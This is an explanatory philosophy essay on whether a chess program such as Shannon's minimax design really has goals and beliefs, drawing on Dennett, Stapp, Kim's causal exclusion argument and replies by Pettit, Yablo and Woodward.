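# Whether a programmed machine has the goals and beliefs attributed to it

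## What does it mean to say that a chess program wants or believes something?

People who play against chess programs, and people who write them, tend to talk about them as they would about a human player. They say that the program wants to protect its king, or that it believes its queen is in danger. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what this talk describes. On the description-only view, a machine's goals and beliefs exist only in what designers or users say about it. Other writers hold that the talk describes something in the machine itself, though they disagree about what.

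Chess suits the dispute because a chess program's workings are simple enough to describe in full. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) gave an early plan for such a program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. Because people generally think that skilful chess requires thinking, he expected a machine that played well to force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what they mean by the word.

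### A worked example

Shannon's plan has two main parts. An evaluation function scores how good a position is, and a search works through possible moves and replies to find the positions to score. The simplest evaluation function adds up the values of each side's pieces and subtracts the opponent's total from the program's. By convention, a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1.

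Suppose the two sides have equal material, so the score is 0, and the program has two moves worth considering. Move A captures a knight but lets the opponent take the program's queen without losing anything in return. Move B captures a pawn and exposes none of the program's pieces.

| Move | Score straight after the move | Opponent's best reply | Score after that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | takes the queen | 3 − 9 = −6 |
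| B | +1 | no reply wins anything back | +1 |

A program that looked one move ahead and stopped would play A, because 3 is more than 1. Shannon's program goes on to the replies. For each of its own moves it scores every position that the opponent could reach next and keeps the lowest of those scores, on the assumption that the opponent will play to push the number down. It then compares the scores it has kept and plays the move with the highest. If P(i, j) is the position after the program's move i and the opponent's reply j, and f is the evaluation function, the program plays the move i that gives

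max over i of ( min over j of f(P(i, j)) ).

Here that is the larger of −6 and +1, so the program plays B. Game theorists call the procedure minimax.

The example assumes that no captures follow the loss of the queen. If the program could recapture, −6 would be the wrong number. Shannon warned that halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is briefly a queen ahead, and the count is meaningless until the exchange is over. He therefore wanted the program to evaluate only quiet positions.

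The program counts pieces, even though the point of the game is checkmate, because no computer can search to the end of every possible game. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side already leads to roughly a thousand positions, and Shannon estimated that a whole game could go about 10^120 ways. His program stops after a few moves and relies on the score. The score accounts for checkmate only because he gave the king a value of 200, and he remarked that any number would do if it exceeded everything else in the sum.

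Shannon's own formula also subtracted half a point for certain weak pawns and added a tenth of a point for each available move. Later programs added many more such terms. *Chess*, a University of Vermont course page (Cafiero, 2026), reprints part of a hand-written evaluation function from the chess engine Stockfish, with separate terms for threats, mobility, the king and many other features. Stockfish has since adopted a trained neural network for scoring positions, and you can't look up a line in such a network that makes a queen worth 9. The small example is useful because every part of it can be inspected.

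### One move, described three times

Take the moment at which the program settles on B. An engineer with unlimited patience could describe it as a pattern of voltages. The record would give the voltage at every point in the circuits at every instant, and the laws of electricity would lead from each instant to the next. The word "queen" would not occur in it. (The physicist Henry Stapp, in *Why Classical Mechanics Cannot Naturally Accommodate Consciousness But Quantum Mechanics Can*, calls a list of local values like this, with no interpretation added, an intrinsic description.)

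A programmer would describe the same moment as a series of steps. In Shannon's scheme the board is a row of 64 whole numbers, one for each square, with 5 for a White queen and −2 for a Black knight. These numbers only label the kinds of piece; the score uses separate values, 9 for a queen and 3 for a knight. One subprogram lists the legal moves, another makes a move by changing the numbers in the row, another computes the score, and a master program compares the scores. These programs are built from elementary orders. One kind makes the machine compare the numbers in two memory boxes and go on to the next order if the first is larger, or jump to a different order if it isn't. When one box holds +1 and the other −6, this order determines which move the machine makes.

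The person playing against the program has a third description, "It wanted to keep its queen," and she might add that it believed the knight was bait. Her description leaves out the boxes and voltages, but it is short and gives her some idea of what to expect if she offers the same bait again. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) built his account of prediction on the example of a chess computer, whose moves one can predict from its physics, its design, or its supposed beliefs and goals.

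### Wanting, believing and being about something

The opponent's sentence ascribes what philosophers call a propositional attitude to the machine. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and an attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing, wanting, hoping or doubting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude, and P is a sentence expressing the proposition. In the chess case, the subject is the program, the attitude is wanting, and the proposition is that the program keeps its queen. The opponent may have a different attitude to the same proposition, such as fear.

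Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief ought to match the world and is false if it does not, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. A player who believes her queen is safe when it is not has made a mistake, but if she only wants it to be safe, she has an unsatisfied desire and has not made that kind of mistake.

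Wants and beliefs are both about something, a property called intentionality. Intending is only one of many states that have this property, although the word suggests doing things on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, beliefs, hopes, loves and hatreds have it too, and so do the words and pictures people use to convey what they think. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, noticed that a person can think of a thing that does not exist. For example, one can look for a horse that does not exist, but one cannot kick it. The chess sentence likewise concerns the loss of a queen, which never took place because the program played B.

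### Which part could be the goal?

If the program does have the goal of keeping its queen, one might hope to find the goal by going through the parts.

The piece values are an obvious candidate for the program's desire to keep its queen. If the queen is worth w instead of 9, move A scores 3 − w against B's score of 1, so the program plays A whenever w is less than 2. With a queen worth 1, it would give her up for a knight. Shannon pointed out that a programmer can change a machine's whole "style" by adjusting such numbers. But the effect of the 9 depends on the other piece values and on how the program compares scores. If every piece value is multiplied by a hundred, the program plays the same moves. If the values stay the same but the last comparison keeps the lowest score instead of the highest, the program gives its queen away. The table also contains no rule that the program must always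 keep its queen. Shannon observed that a machine of this type "will readily sacrifice a queen" if its search finds more material, or checkmate, a few moves later. Whatever "it wanted to keep its queen" describes, that want is specific to this position and can be overridden by others.

The rule that picks the move with the highest value looks closer to an act of choosing, though "picks" means only that one move is left in memory when the comparisons end. But the rule has no connection with queens. With a different evaluation function, the same rule would play a different board game or play chess to lose. A goal of keeping the queen has to be about the queen, and the rule alone is not. Perhaps the goal is the rule and the values working together. "The goal" would then refer to an arrangement of parts, and one could not point to a single line of code as the goal.

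The source code also contains text that the programmer wrote for human readers. She may have typed a comment such as "keep the queen safe" beside the evaluation function, but the computer skips comments, and the program would play exactly the same without it. The names she gives to pieces of code do not affect play either. One function in the Stockfish extract has a name beginning with "threats", and it would return the same numbers if it were called F17. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 about colleagues who labelled parts of their programs "GOAL" or "UNDERSTAND" and then treated the label as an achievement. In the passage reprinted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he advises such a programmer to rename the main loop "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it does what the old name promised. According to a column in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's,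 such names record what the programmer would like the code to do. McDermott's test removes one bad reason for thinking that G0034 is a goal, but it does not prove that it isn't one.

Beliefs raise the same puzzle. The row of 64 numbers is a fair candidate for a belief about where the pieces stand, because the program updates it after every move and plays badly if the numbers are wrong. It is harder to find something in the program that corresponds to the belief "My queen is in danger." The program computes −6 for move A, but the loss of a rook and a pawn would also give −6, so the number does not single out the queen. During the search, the machine briefly stores a version of the board with the queen gone, then overwrites it. Shannon sketched another design in which the machine would keep an explicit, constantly revised list of tactical facts, such as that a bishop pins the Black knight on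 a certain square. That program would have an entry for the danger to the queen. Theories of belief differ on whether a program needs such an entry to believe that its queen is in danger.

### The ontological question and its neighbours

Ontology is the study of what exists. When an opponent says that the chess program wants or believes something, the ontological question is whether the machine has that goal or belief, or whether there are only circuits and a human habit of speech.

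Whether a machine has goals may be a separate question from whether it is conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be that machine. People can have attitudes they are not conscious of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of grammar, where on one disputed account every fluent speaker knows the rules of her language, though hardly anyone can state them. So a machine without experience might still have goals. Some theories do link the two, however. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that on a hedonic theory of desire, which ties desire to pleasure, artificial systems that cannot be conscious would seem unable to desire anything. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) notes that "belief" and "desire" usually refer to states of a mind, whereas researchers speak of a system's "models" and "goals" without implying that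 it has a mind. He is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, while allowing that it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense.

It is plainly convenient to describe a chess program as having goals. Dennett reported that by 1971 the best chess computers had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent did better to ask what the most rational move would be. He called treating the machine this way a pragmatic decision, and added that anyone may refuse and "accept its checkmates". *The Intentional Stance*, a course page, describes a hypothetical player who thinks that the machine is threatening her knight in order to expose her queen. This thought helps her find a reply just as much whether or not the machine contains any such plan. Convenience alone therefore does not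 settle whether the machine has goals and beliefs, although some philosophers think that having a belief requires only that attributing it be convenient and sufficiently reliable.

To the question whether "it wanted to keep its queen" is true, philosophers have offered answers of roughly these kinds:

- It is false, because the machine has no wants; eliminativists, who reject the everyday theory of the mind altogether, would say the same of the opponent.
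- It is a metaphor, as Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, holds of the remark that an automatic door "knows when to open".
- It is true relative to an interpreter, who makes sense of the machine's moves by treating it as a rational player with that want.
- It is true of a pattern in the moves that the machine makes and would make, and the pattern is there whether or not anyone has noticed it.
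- It is true of an inner state, which represents the queen's safety or does the work in the machine that a want does in a person.
- It is true only by derivation, because the machine's states get their connection with queens from the people who built or use it, much as ink on paper gets its meaning from writers and readers.

Some of these answers are compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for instance, that many philosophers define a belief by its causal role and also take it to be an inner representation, while others accept the causal definition but treat the inner states as posits of an interpreter's theory. Someone may also give one answer for wants and another for beliefs, or attribute wants and beliefs to a complicated program but not to a thermostat.

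## If classical physics contains only particles and fields, can a machine contain goals?

The engineer's record of the chess machine's voltages does not contain the word "queen". In 1995 Stapp based an argument about beliefs on complete records of this kind. He was writing about classical physics, which describes the world as particles and fields and which physicists replaced with quantum mechanics in the 1920s. (A field has a value at every point in space, as a weather map might show a temperature for every town.) Stapp argued that a belief exists in this description only as a way somebody groups these local values together.

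Stapp's subject was the brain, and he wanted to show that classical physics cannot account for consciousness. He does not discuss chess machines, so applying his argument to one extends it. In *Values and the Quantum Conception of Man*, Stapp (1995) does compare people with machines, but he was complaining that classical mechanics had taught people to see themselves as devices running on automatic, not asking whether machines have goals. Still, the extension is small, because most of the argument depends on what classical physics is like and very little on what brains are like.

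### A grid of small computers

Stapp asks his readers to imagine simulating a brain with an enormous number of small computers, one for each point in a fine grid that covers the brain over some period of time. Each computer stores a few numbers, the values of the fields at its point. It receives numbers only from the computers at neighbouring points a moment earlier, and uses them to work out how the fields are changing nearby and calculate its own values. The simulation moves forward in time step by step. If the grid covers N places and there are M fields (Stapp suggests about ten), a complete record of the brain at one moment has N × M entries.

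That record is the intrinsic description. Stapp compares it to a list of the colour and brightness of each pixel on a television screen. The list does not include the fact that the picture shows Winston Churchill, or even that pixel 1000 has the same values as pixel 1256. An intrinsic description of a steam engine would likewise give the field values at each point, with no entry for a piston or a drive shaft.

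An extrinsic description is one that an outside observer could form by looking at all the numbers together. The observer can treat a huge collection of entries as a single thing and call it a face or a piston. The small computers can't do this, because each has access only to its neighbours.

A much smaller grid, a row of eight cells, shows the difference. At each tick, the first cell takes 0 and every other cell takes the number that the cell on its left held one tick earlier.

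| Tick | Numbers in the eight cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 2 5 2 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 2 5 2 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 2 5 2 0 0 |

Anyone who looks at the table sees a hump moving to the right, but no cell stores a hump, and the rule for changing the cells does not refer to one. Stapp counts waves, vortices, pistons, and beliefs as functional entities of this sort.

### The argument in steps

With "belief" standing in for any functional entity, Stapp's reasoning goes roughly like this:

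1. A list of local values completely specifies the state of a classical system.
2. Each value changes only in response to the values next to it, and these local changes determine everything that the system does.
3. A belief spans many places, and no single entry in the list records it.
4. So the belief belongs to the extrinsic description.
5. So the belief is nothing over and above the local elements, and it contributes nothing to the system's behaviour beyond what they contribute.

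Stapp borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who described a belief as an entry in a "belief register" that feeds control information into the brain's program. Stapp supposes that such an entry would physically be a correlation between activities across a large part of the brain. People may think of it as one thing because that is a convenient shorthand. Insisting that it really is one thing, and more than the sum of those activities, would add something to classical physics that has no effects of its own and that no experiment could detect.

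The third step also applies to a chess machine, even though the machine has actual registers. When Shannon's program scores the move that loses the queen, it stores the number −6 in one memory box, but that box is a single place only from the programmer's point of view. On Stapp's grid it would cover a vast number of points, and the intrinsic description would include the field values at each of them but not the fact that together they store −6. The same is true of the order that compares two boxes, and of the row of 64 numbers that represents the board.

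The steps of Stapp's argument apply to the stored −6 just as they apply to the desire to keep the queen. A different argument is therefore needed to support the view, which many people find natural, that the program is really in the machine while its goals are only a manner of speaking.

### Does being left off the list mean not being there?

The first two steps are true by definition of an idealised classical machine. A real chess computer is not classical, and Stapp himself remarks that engineers need quantum theory to understand the materials in a transistor, but this makes little difference to the question about goals. Ludwig (1995), in *Why the Difference Between Quantum and Classical Physics is Irrelevant*, replied to Stapp that we can describe a computer's functional organisation however fundamental physics turns out.

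The third step is also true, but it applies to almost everything. A wooden chess queen and the table under it both span many points of the grid.

A thing can exist even if the intrinsic description has no entry for it. Suppose one computer has a cooling fan and another doesn't. The word "fan" appears in neither computer's intrinsic description, but the values differ, because a group of them in one description amounts to rotating blades. So whether a machine contains a fan, or a goal, doesn't depend on whether the word appears in its intrinsic description.

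Scientists sometimes reason in a similar way about brains. *Quantum Physics in Neuroscience and Psychology*, by Schwartz, Stapp and Beauregard, says that most research on how brains produce behaviour assumes that words like "feeling" and "effort" can be left out of causal explanations because the brain consists of particles and fields. The paper blames classical physics for this assumption and argues for replacing it. But one could accept classical physics and still reject the inference, because the word "fan" is also missing from a description in terms of particles and fields, and the fan still cools the computer.

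Ludwig's main reply to Stapp is that even if each entry in the list is about a single point, the entries together can provide information about the whole. Take a screen with three pixels, each either on or off. There are eight possible pictures, and the first and third pixels match in four of them: all on, all off, only the middle one on, and only the middle one off. No single entry records the match, but the three entries together determine it, without an observer having to add anything.

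The two facts missing from Stapp's list of television pixels are therefore of different kinds. We can deduce from the list that pixel 1000 matches pixel 1256, but not that the picture shows Churchill. An actor made up to look like him could produce exactly the same pixels, so whether the picture shows Churchill depends on who was in front of the camera.

The chess machine involves both kinds of fact. The state of the circuits and the way they work determine whether the program gives one move a higher score than another. But whether the score has anything to do with a *queen* may depend on things outside the machine, such as the board it is connected to and the people who use it. Ludwig mentions externalism, the view that what someone's thoughts are about depends partly on their causal relations to things around them. If something like that is true of machines, the list would have to cover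 the machine's surroundings and perhaps its history, but it would still be a list of local values.

The fourth step is also ambiguous. Someone has to form an extrinsic description, but the thing it describes may exist without an observer. In the row of eight cells, the peak of the hump reaches the last cell at tick 5 whether or not anybody is watching. The description-only view follows from Stapp's premises only if goals, unlike humps, depend on the describer, and the example of the grid of small computers does not show that they do.

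### Supervenience

Philosophers say that the hump supervenes on the cells, which means roughly that the hump could not be different unless some cell was different.

On Ludwig's more exact definition, a property P supervenes on a family of properties if the laws of nature guarantee that anything with a property from the family has P, and that anything with P has some property from the family. For the chess machine, let P be ranking the safe move above the move that loses the queen. The family then consists of all the circuit states that produce this ranking, including states of a machine that counts a queen as 9 and states of a machine that multiplies every piece value by a hundred. It could also include states of machines built from different components.

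It follows that two machines with identical circuits in the same physical state can't rank the moves differently. To change the ranking, a programmer has to change something physical. But two machines can rank the moves the same way and have hardly any voltages in common. This is one reason to mention the ranking separately, since it identifies something very different machines share that a list of one machine's voltages would not reveal.

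The philosopher Kim defended the view that the world is basically physical. Stapp's *Physicalism Versus Quantum Mechanics* quotes him as holding that what happens in a person's mental life depends wholly on what happens in the body. Stapp rejects this for people and says philosophers got the idea from classical physics.

Supervenience is weaker than reduction. A property is reducible to the basic list if someone who knew the whole list, and understood what the property was, could work out whether the machine had it. The ranking of moves is reducible in this sense. But some philosophers, called emergentists, hold that a mental property can depend on physical ones by a law of nature even though nobody could deduce it from the physics of the parts. Such a property would supervene on the circuits without being reducible to them. The possibilities look like this:

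| Item | Does it have its own entry in the intrinsic description? | Does it follow from that description? | Is it real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field value at one point | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cooling fan | No | Yes | Yes |
| An emergent property, if there are any | No | No | Yes |
| A tiny player hidden in the circuits | No | No | No |

The fan and the tiny player have the same answer in the first column but opposite answers in the last. Stapp's first three steps put a machine's goals in one of the lower three rows but don't determine which one.

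### Pistons and goals

Stapp accepts that people can identify pistons in a steam engine and that doing so helps them understand how the engine behaves. He denies that a group of local elements gains any extra "beingness" by working as a piston. Pointing out that steam engines have pistons therefore does not refute him, but it does show how weak his conclusion is. If the chess machine lacks a goal only in the sense in which a steam engine lacks a piston, his argument does not threaten the view of most people who think that the machine has goals. The philosopher of physics David Wallace goes further and argues that physicists themselves treat such higher-level patterns as real.

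The argument does rule out the idea that a goal is a desire separate from the machine's circuits that pushes them towards the right move. In a classical machine, such a desire would make no difference, since the circuits would reach the same move without it.

Stapp thought his conclusion was a serious one because of conscious experience. A thought, he says, is experienced as a whole, and an aggregate of independent local elements is not a whole in the required sense. He adds that people's direct awareness of their thoughts is the only reason for wanting to put such wholes into classical physics in the first place. (His own solution is to turn to quantum mechanics, where he thinks the description of a brain does include states of the entire brain.)

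This part of the argument does not transfer easily to chess. Nobody has direct awareness of a chess machine's thoughts, and an opponent sees only its moves. The machine's goal also does not have to be a single undivided thing. If the goal of winning material consists of the piece values and the move-selection rule working together, then showing that it is an aggregate does not show that the machine lacks the goal. Stapp's worry would apply only if having a goal required having experiences.

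### The missing premise

Something has to be added to the argument before it can show that a chess machine has no goals, and Ludwig's account of the mind-body problem helps to identify it. He presents the problem as four propositions, each of them plausible, that cannot all be true. His propositions are about mental properties in general. Rewritten for the chess machine, they are:

1. The machine has goals.
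2. Its smallest parts do not have goals.
3. Nobody can define what a goal is in purely non-mental terms.
4. From a complete description of the smallest parts and their relations, one could deduce every feature of the machine.

If the last three propositions are true, the first is false. By the fourth, the machine's goals would have to follow from a description of its parts, and by the second, that description does not mention goals. The goals could follow from it only through a definition connecting the two, and by the third, no such definition exists.

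People who hold the description-only view of machines reject the first proposition. Panpsychists, who think that even the simplest things have mental properties, would reject the second. Functionalists reject the third because they define mental states by what those states do, and emergentists reject the fourth.

Stapp's picture of classical physics supports the second and fourth propositions but not the third, because his grid would look the same whether the third was true or false. The corresponding claim about pistons is false. A piston is a part that slides back and forth in a cylinder under pressure and drives a rod, so someone with enough patience could check from the positions of the particles whether an engine contains one. That is why the intrinsic description can leave out pistons without harm.

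The question about the chess machine is therefore whether "goal" is like "piston" in this respect. The goal of winning material could be defined simply: a machine has it if the machine regularly works out which of its moves will win the most material and then plays that move. Shannon's machine meets this definition when its evaluation function counts only pieces, and one could in principle confirm this from the voltages and the wiring. But "works out" would also need a definition, perhaps in terms of how the numbers in memory correspond to positions on the board.

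Someone may object that a machine could satisfy any definition of this kind without really wanting anything. Perhaps real wanting requires experience, or states that are about chess pieces independently of how people use them. This person accepts the third proposition and may be right, but their reason comes from their view of what wanting is, and it would be the same if the machine ran on entirely different physics.

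Ludwig's reason for the third proposition is that thinking beings with no material bodies seem conceivable. This does not obviously count against a functional definition, which identifies a state by what it has to do, whatever it consists of. Under such a definition, even a ghost could want to win at chess if something in it played the right functional role.

### Do functional entities have effects?

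The fifth step is that a belief contributes nothing beyond what its parts contribute, and Stapp's two descriptions of this are hard to reconcile. In the paper with the grid, he wrote that the apparent efficacy of functional entities is "basically an illusion". His reason was that local events determine the whole course of action without reference to such entities. Yet in *The Hard Problem*, a paper from the same year, he allowed that classical laws can make particles and fields gather into "causally efficacious functional entities". There he denied only that this could produce a "new mode of beingness" beyond that of the particles and fields.

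Taken literally, these statements conflict, because an entity does not have effects if its having them is an illusion. But both can be true if the illusion is that the entity has effects *in addition to* those of its parts. The grid paper gives some support for this reading. When Stapp explains why a belief does not fit into classical physics as a further entity, he says that it would have no effects beyond those of its local components. This is compatible with the components having effects together.

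His later papers fit this reading better than they fit the word "illusion". In *On Quantum Theories of the Mind*, Stapp (1997) replied to Alwyn Scott, who had asked whether liquid water isn't essentially different from the gases hydrogen and oxygen. Stapp answered "Of course it is!" and explained that atoms can behave very differently in a group than alone because of how they interact. He still held that in classical mechanics every large thing breaks down into its tiny parts "without any loss". But if nothing is lost, whatever the large thing does must also be present in the parts taken together. A piston, for example, still pushes on a rod when the push is described as forces between particles.

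Stapp (1999), in *Attention, Intention, and Will in Quantum Physics*, wrote that we can accurately say the heat of a flame made a piece of paper catch fire, or a tornado tore the roofs off houses. But in classical physics, he argued, these large-scale causes are "mere mathematical reorganizations" of microscopic ones. They may be far more useful to people in practice, but in principle one could do without them. He added that people's experiences did not set fire to the paper and only help people identify what did.

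This is a reasonable model of the chess machine. If the −6 in memory is an arrangement of voltages, then saying that the low score led the machine to reject the move is like saying that the tornado tore off the roofs. Both statements are true, and both leave out an enormous amount of detail. A complete record of the voltages would also explain the machine's choice without mentioning the score. Some philosophers argue that the score therefore has no effect of its own, which is known as the causal exclusion argument.

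## Can a goal make a difference when the circuits already determine the move?

Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known version of the causal exclusion argument. Some philosophers think that mental states depend entirely on the body but are not reducible to bodily states. Kim (2005) argued in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* that these philosophers cannot also hold that mental states have effects. Someone could similarly think that a chess machine's goal depends on its circuits but is not just a pattern of voltages, because a machine with quite different circuits could have the same goal.

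### Kim's argument

Kim's argument has four premises:

1. *Closure.* If a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time.
2. *Exclusion.* If an event has a sufficient cause at a certain time, no other event at that time is also a cause of it, unless the effect is overdetermined.
3. *Supervenience.* What happens in the body determines what happens in the mind.
4. *Irreducibility.* Mental properties are not reducible to physical ones.

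An effect is overdetermined when it has two separate causes and either would have been enough, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), most philosophers in this debate deny that this happens every time somebody acts.

Suppose that the chess machine wants to keep its queen, and that this want makes it settle on move B. Settling on B depends on the circuits, so the want can cause it only by causing the right pattern of voltages. (Kim compares this to a headache, which one can relieve only by acting on the brain.) But the want also depends on the circuits, and the circuit state underlying it was already enough to produce those voltages. The voltages therefore seem to have two sufficient causes, the want and the circuit state. By the fourth premise the two are distinct, and by the second, one must be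 rejected as a cause. Rejecting the circuit state doesn't help, because closure would then require another physical cause and the same choice would arise again, so the want must be the one that has no effect.

On this picture, the machine's wants and decisions are like the successive shadows of a moving car, which come in a regular order although none of them causes the next. Stapp similarly claims that functional entities have no causal effect, but Kim's premises include nothing about classical physics.

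### Is the exact voltage the right cause to name?

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit replied that a property can matter to an effect in two ways. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, physical properties produce behaviour, while higher-level properties help to explain it. Pettit defines the second way in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*. A circuit state *realizes* a higher-level property if the machine has the property by being in that state. The property *programs for* an effect if its actual realizer leads to the effect and any other possible realizer would have too.

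In this position the machine plays A if its stored value for the queen is below 2 and B if the value is above 2. Engineers could store a value above 2 in many kinds of memory, and each would lead to B. The property of counting the queen as more than 2 therefore programs for B. A record of the voltages would show how the machine reached B this time, but not that other voltages would also have led to B.

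Pettit also describes a stricter relation. A property makes a difference to an effect if it programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence. Counting the queen as exactly 9 programs for B but doesn't make a difference, since a machine that counted her as 8 would play B anyway. Counting her as more than 2 does make a difference, setting aside the tie at exactly 2. Christian List and Peter Menzies used difference-making to answer Kim, but Pettit thinks programming gives a simpler answer.

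Some critics reply that a property can program for an effect without causing it, as in the video game Pong. The computer works out where to draw both the ball and the paddle, so the picture of the paddle does not push the picture of the ball when the ball seems to bounce off it. If the program model counts the contact as a cause of the bounce, its standard for what counts as a cause is too loose.

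Stephen Yablo makes the bolder claim that higher-level properties can be the causes. *Proportionality* (2021) retells his example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo says the target's being red caused her to peck and its being scarlet did not, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. He calls a cause like this proportional to its effect.

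Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, turns this into a test. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. A genuine cause must screen off anything it is part of, and none of its own parts may screen it off. "Part" has a logical sense here: being red is part of being scarlet. The candidates in the chess machine come out as follows:

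| Candidate cause of playing B | What would have happened otherwise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The exact voltages that store the 9 | Different voltages storing a 9 would also lead to B | Too specific |
| The queen counts as exactly 9 | A queen worth 8 would also lead to B | Too specific |
| The queen counts as more than 2 | A queen worth less than 2 would lead to A | Proportional |
| The queen has some value | A queen worth 1 has a value, but leads to A | Too general |

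So on Yablo's account, the exact voltages are not what caused the machine to play B.

*Crimson brain, red mind* objects that minds and brains are not related as red and scarlet are. Scarlet is a specific version of red, and the paper argues that a property cannot be a specific version, in this sense, of more than one general property. Yet one state of the chess machine's memory may realize both a queen value above 2 and a rook value above 2. Yablo's talk of parts seems less open to this objection, because being red is also part of being red and round.

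Another problem is that the verdict changes with the description of the effect. If we ask why the machine's output had exactly these voltages, and not merely why it played B, the exact voltages inside the machine become the better answer. Saying that the queen's value caused the move and the voltages caused its electrical form still leaves the move with two sufficient causes, because voltages that guarantee the form also guarantee the move. Defenders answer that this is harmless because the two causes, unlike the stones at the window, are not independent. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* concludes that anyone defending higher-level causes against Kim should not rely on proportionality.

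### Changing the queen's value

James Woodward's account of causation starts from experiments. Roughly, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, describes an intervention as an unconfounded manipulation, meaning it must not affect the outcome by a separate route.

Suppose an engineer lowers the queen's value from 9 to 1 and leaves the rest of the program alone. Move A now scores 3 − 1 = 2, which beats B's 1, and the program gives up its queen. She then restores the 9, moves it to another memory location, and changes the program to read it from there. Many voltages differ from those in the original machine, but A scores −6 again and the machine plays B.

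The machine might also have a screen that displays −6 while the program considers A. If the engineer changes the display to +2, the machine still plays B. The number on the screen is like one of Kim's shadows, because changing it doesn't affect the machine's next move, whereas changing the stored value can.

But the engineer could not lower the queen's value without changing some voltages, and perhaps the voltages alone caused the machine's move. A strict test might require her to change the value while holding every voltage fixed, which supervenience makes impossible. Woodward rejects this requirement, which would make every higher-level variable causally inert within his framework. He says that an intervention on such a variable changes its realizer at the same time. In the chess machine, the voltages that store the 9 realize the queen's value, so they are not a separate route from that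 value to the move. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, had already argued that standard exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about such cases.

Not everyone accepts that interventions favour higher-level causes. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) still count causal exclusion among the most prominent objections to mental causation. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) reports that Gebharter has argued that causal Bayesian networks, on which Woodward's account relies, support Kim. These networks are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probabilities of the effects given their causes. Someone might think they support Kim because, once you know the complete state of the chess machine's circuits, learning the queen's value tells you nothing more about the next move.

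The reverse is also true, though, as long as the machine works properly. If you know the position, the piece values and the procedure for choosing a move, knowing the voltages as well doesn't help you predict the move. But if something breaks, such as a chip overheating, an engineer could predict what the chip will do from the voltages but not from the piece values.

### Kim's answer

Kim could accept every result of the engineer's experiment. He grants that mental events and their supposed effects go together in a lawful way, and that this supports claims about what would have happened otherwise. But he thinks these regularities arise from the underlying physical causes. For him, causation means that one event produces another, which he considers in many ways stronger than dependence. Lowering the queen's value shows that the move depends on the value, but not that the value produces the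 move.

Russo (2016), in *Kim's dilemma*, denies that mental causation is productive and appeals to double prevention, in which one event stops something that would have stopped the effect. Someone who pulls out a bath plug removes what was holding the water back, but does not push it down the drain. Transistors may present a similar problem for Kim. The signal at a transistor's gate lets a current through, but the current's energy comes from the power supply. If only production counts as causation, some of the voltages in the machine may not be causes of the move either.

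Kim recommended giving up the fourth premise where possible, rather than concluding that beliefs and desires do nothing. On his account, one reduces a mental property by defining it by its typical causes and effects and then finding the physical state that fits the definition. He saw reason to think this would work for states such as beliefs, but not for the felt quality of conscious experience. If the goal of keeping the queen can be defined this way, then the machine's having that goal on this occasion is just its circuits being in a certain state. The exclusion premise applies only to distinct causes, so the goal has whatever effects that circuit state has. Kim's argument therefore counts against the machine's goals having effects only if those goals cannot be defined by their causes and effects. Stapp's argument also needed that premise but left it out.

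The reduction has a drawback. Kim holds that if very different physical states realize the same mental property, the property has different causal powers in different cases and lacks the unity that scientists expect of a natural kind. Yet two chess machines with entirely different hardware would respond the same way to the engineer's experiment, since either would play A if the engineer lowered the queen's value to 1.

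A functional definition may also seem to make the explanation empty. If wanting to keep the queen is just being in a state that causes queen-saving moves, then "the want caused the move" seems to mean only "the cause of the move caused the move". Answering a similar objection about people's reasons, Donald Davidson pointed out that "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is uninformative but true, and that one can also describe that cause as the lighting of a match. Someone who identifies the machine's goal with its realizer can likewise describe the cause of the move as the piece values and the search.

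Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether Kim's argument would leave any causes above the level of fundamental physics. A circuit's voltages are also above that level. If goals lose their effects to the circuits beneath them, the circuits should lose theirs to the particles, and then the circuits would not determine the move either. Anyone who dismisses the goal but keeps the circuits has to explain why the argument stops there. They could say that voltages are reducible to particle physics and goals are not, but the dispute is about whether goals are reducible.

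### A goal, or a number that people call one?

Even if the queen's value is a cause, it may not be a goal. We can learn more by changing the search as well. If the program ignores the opponent's replies, A scores +3 whatever the queen is worth.

| | Queen worth 9 | Queen worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Program checks replies | A = −6, B = +1; plays B | A = +2, B = +1; plays A |
| Program ignores replies | A = +3, B = +1; plays A | A = +3, B = +1; plays A |

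If the queen is worth 9 but the machine doesn't examine replies, it loses her because it never computes that the opponent can take her. The opponent would say that it hadn't seen the danger. If the queen is worth 1 and the machine examines every reply, it computes the loss and plays A anyway, and the opponent would say that it didn't care. The queen's value affects the move only if the machine works out what will happen to her. Similarly, wanting to keep something usually affects what a person does only if they have some idea of how they might lose it.

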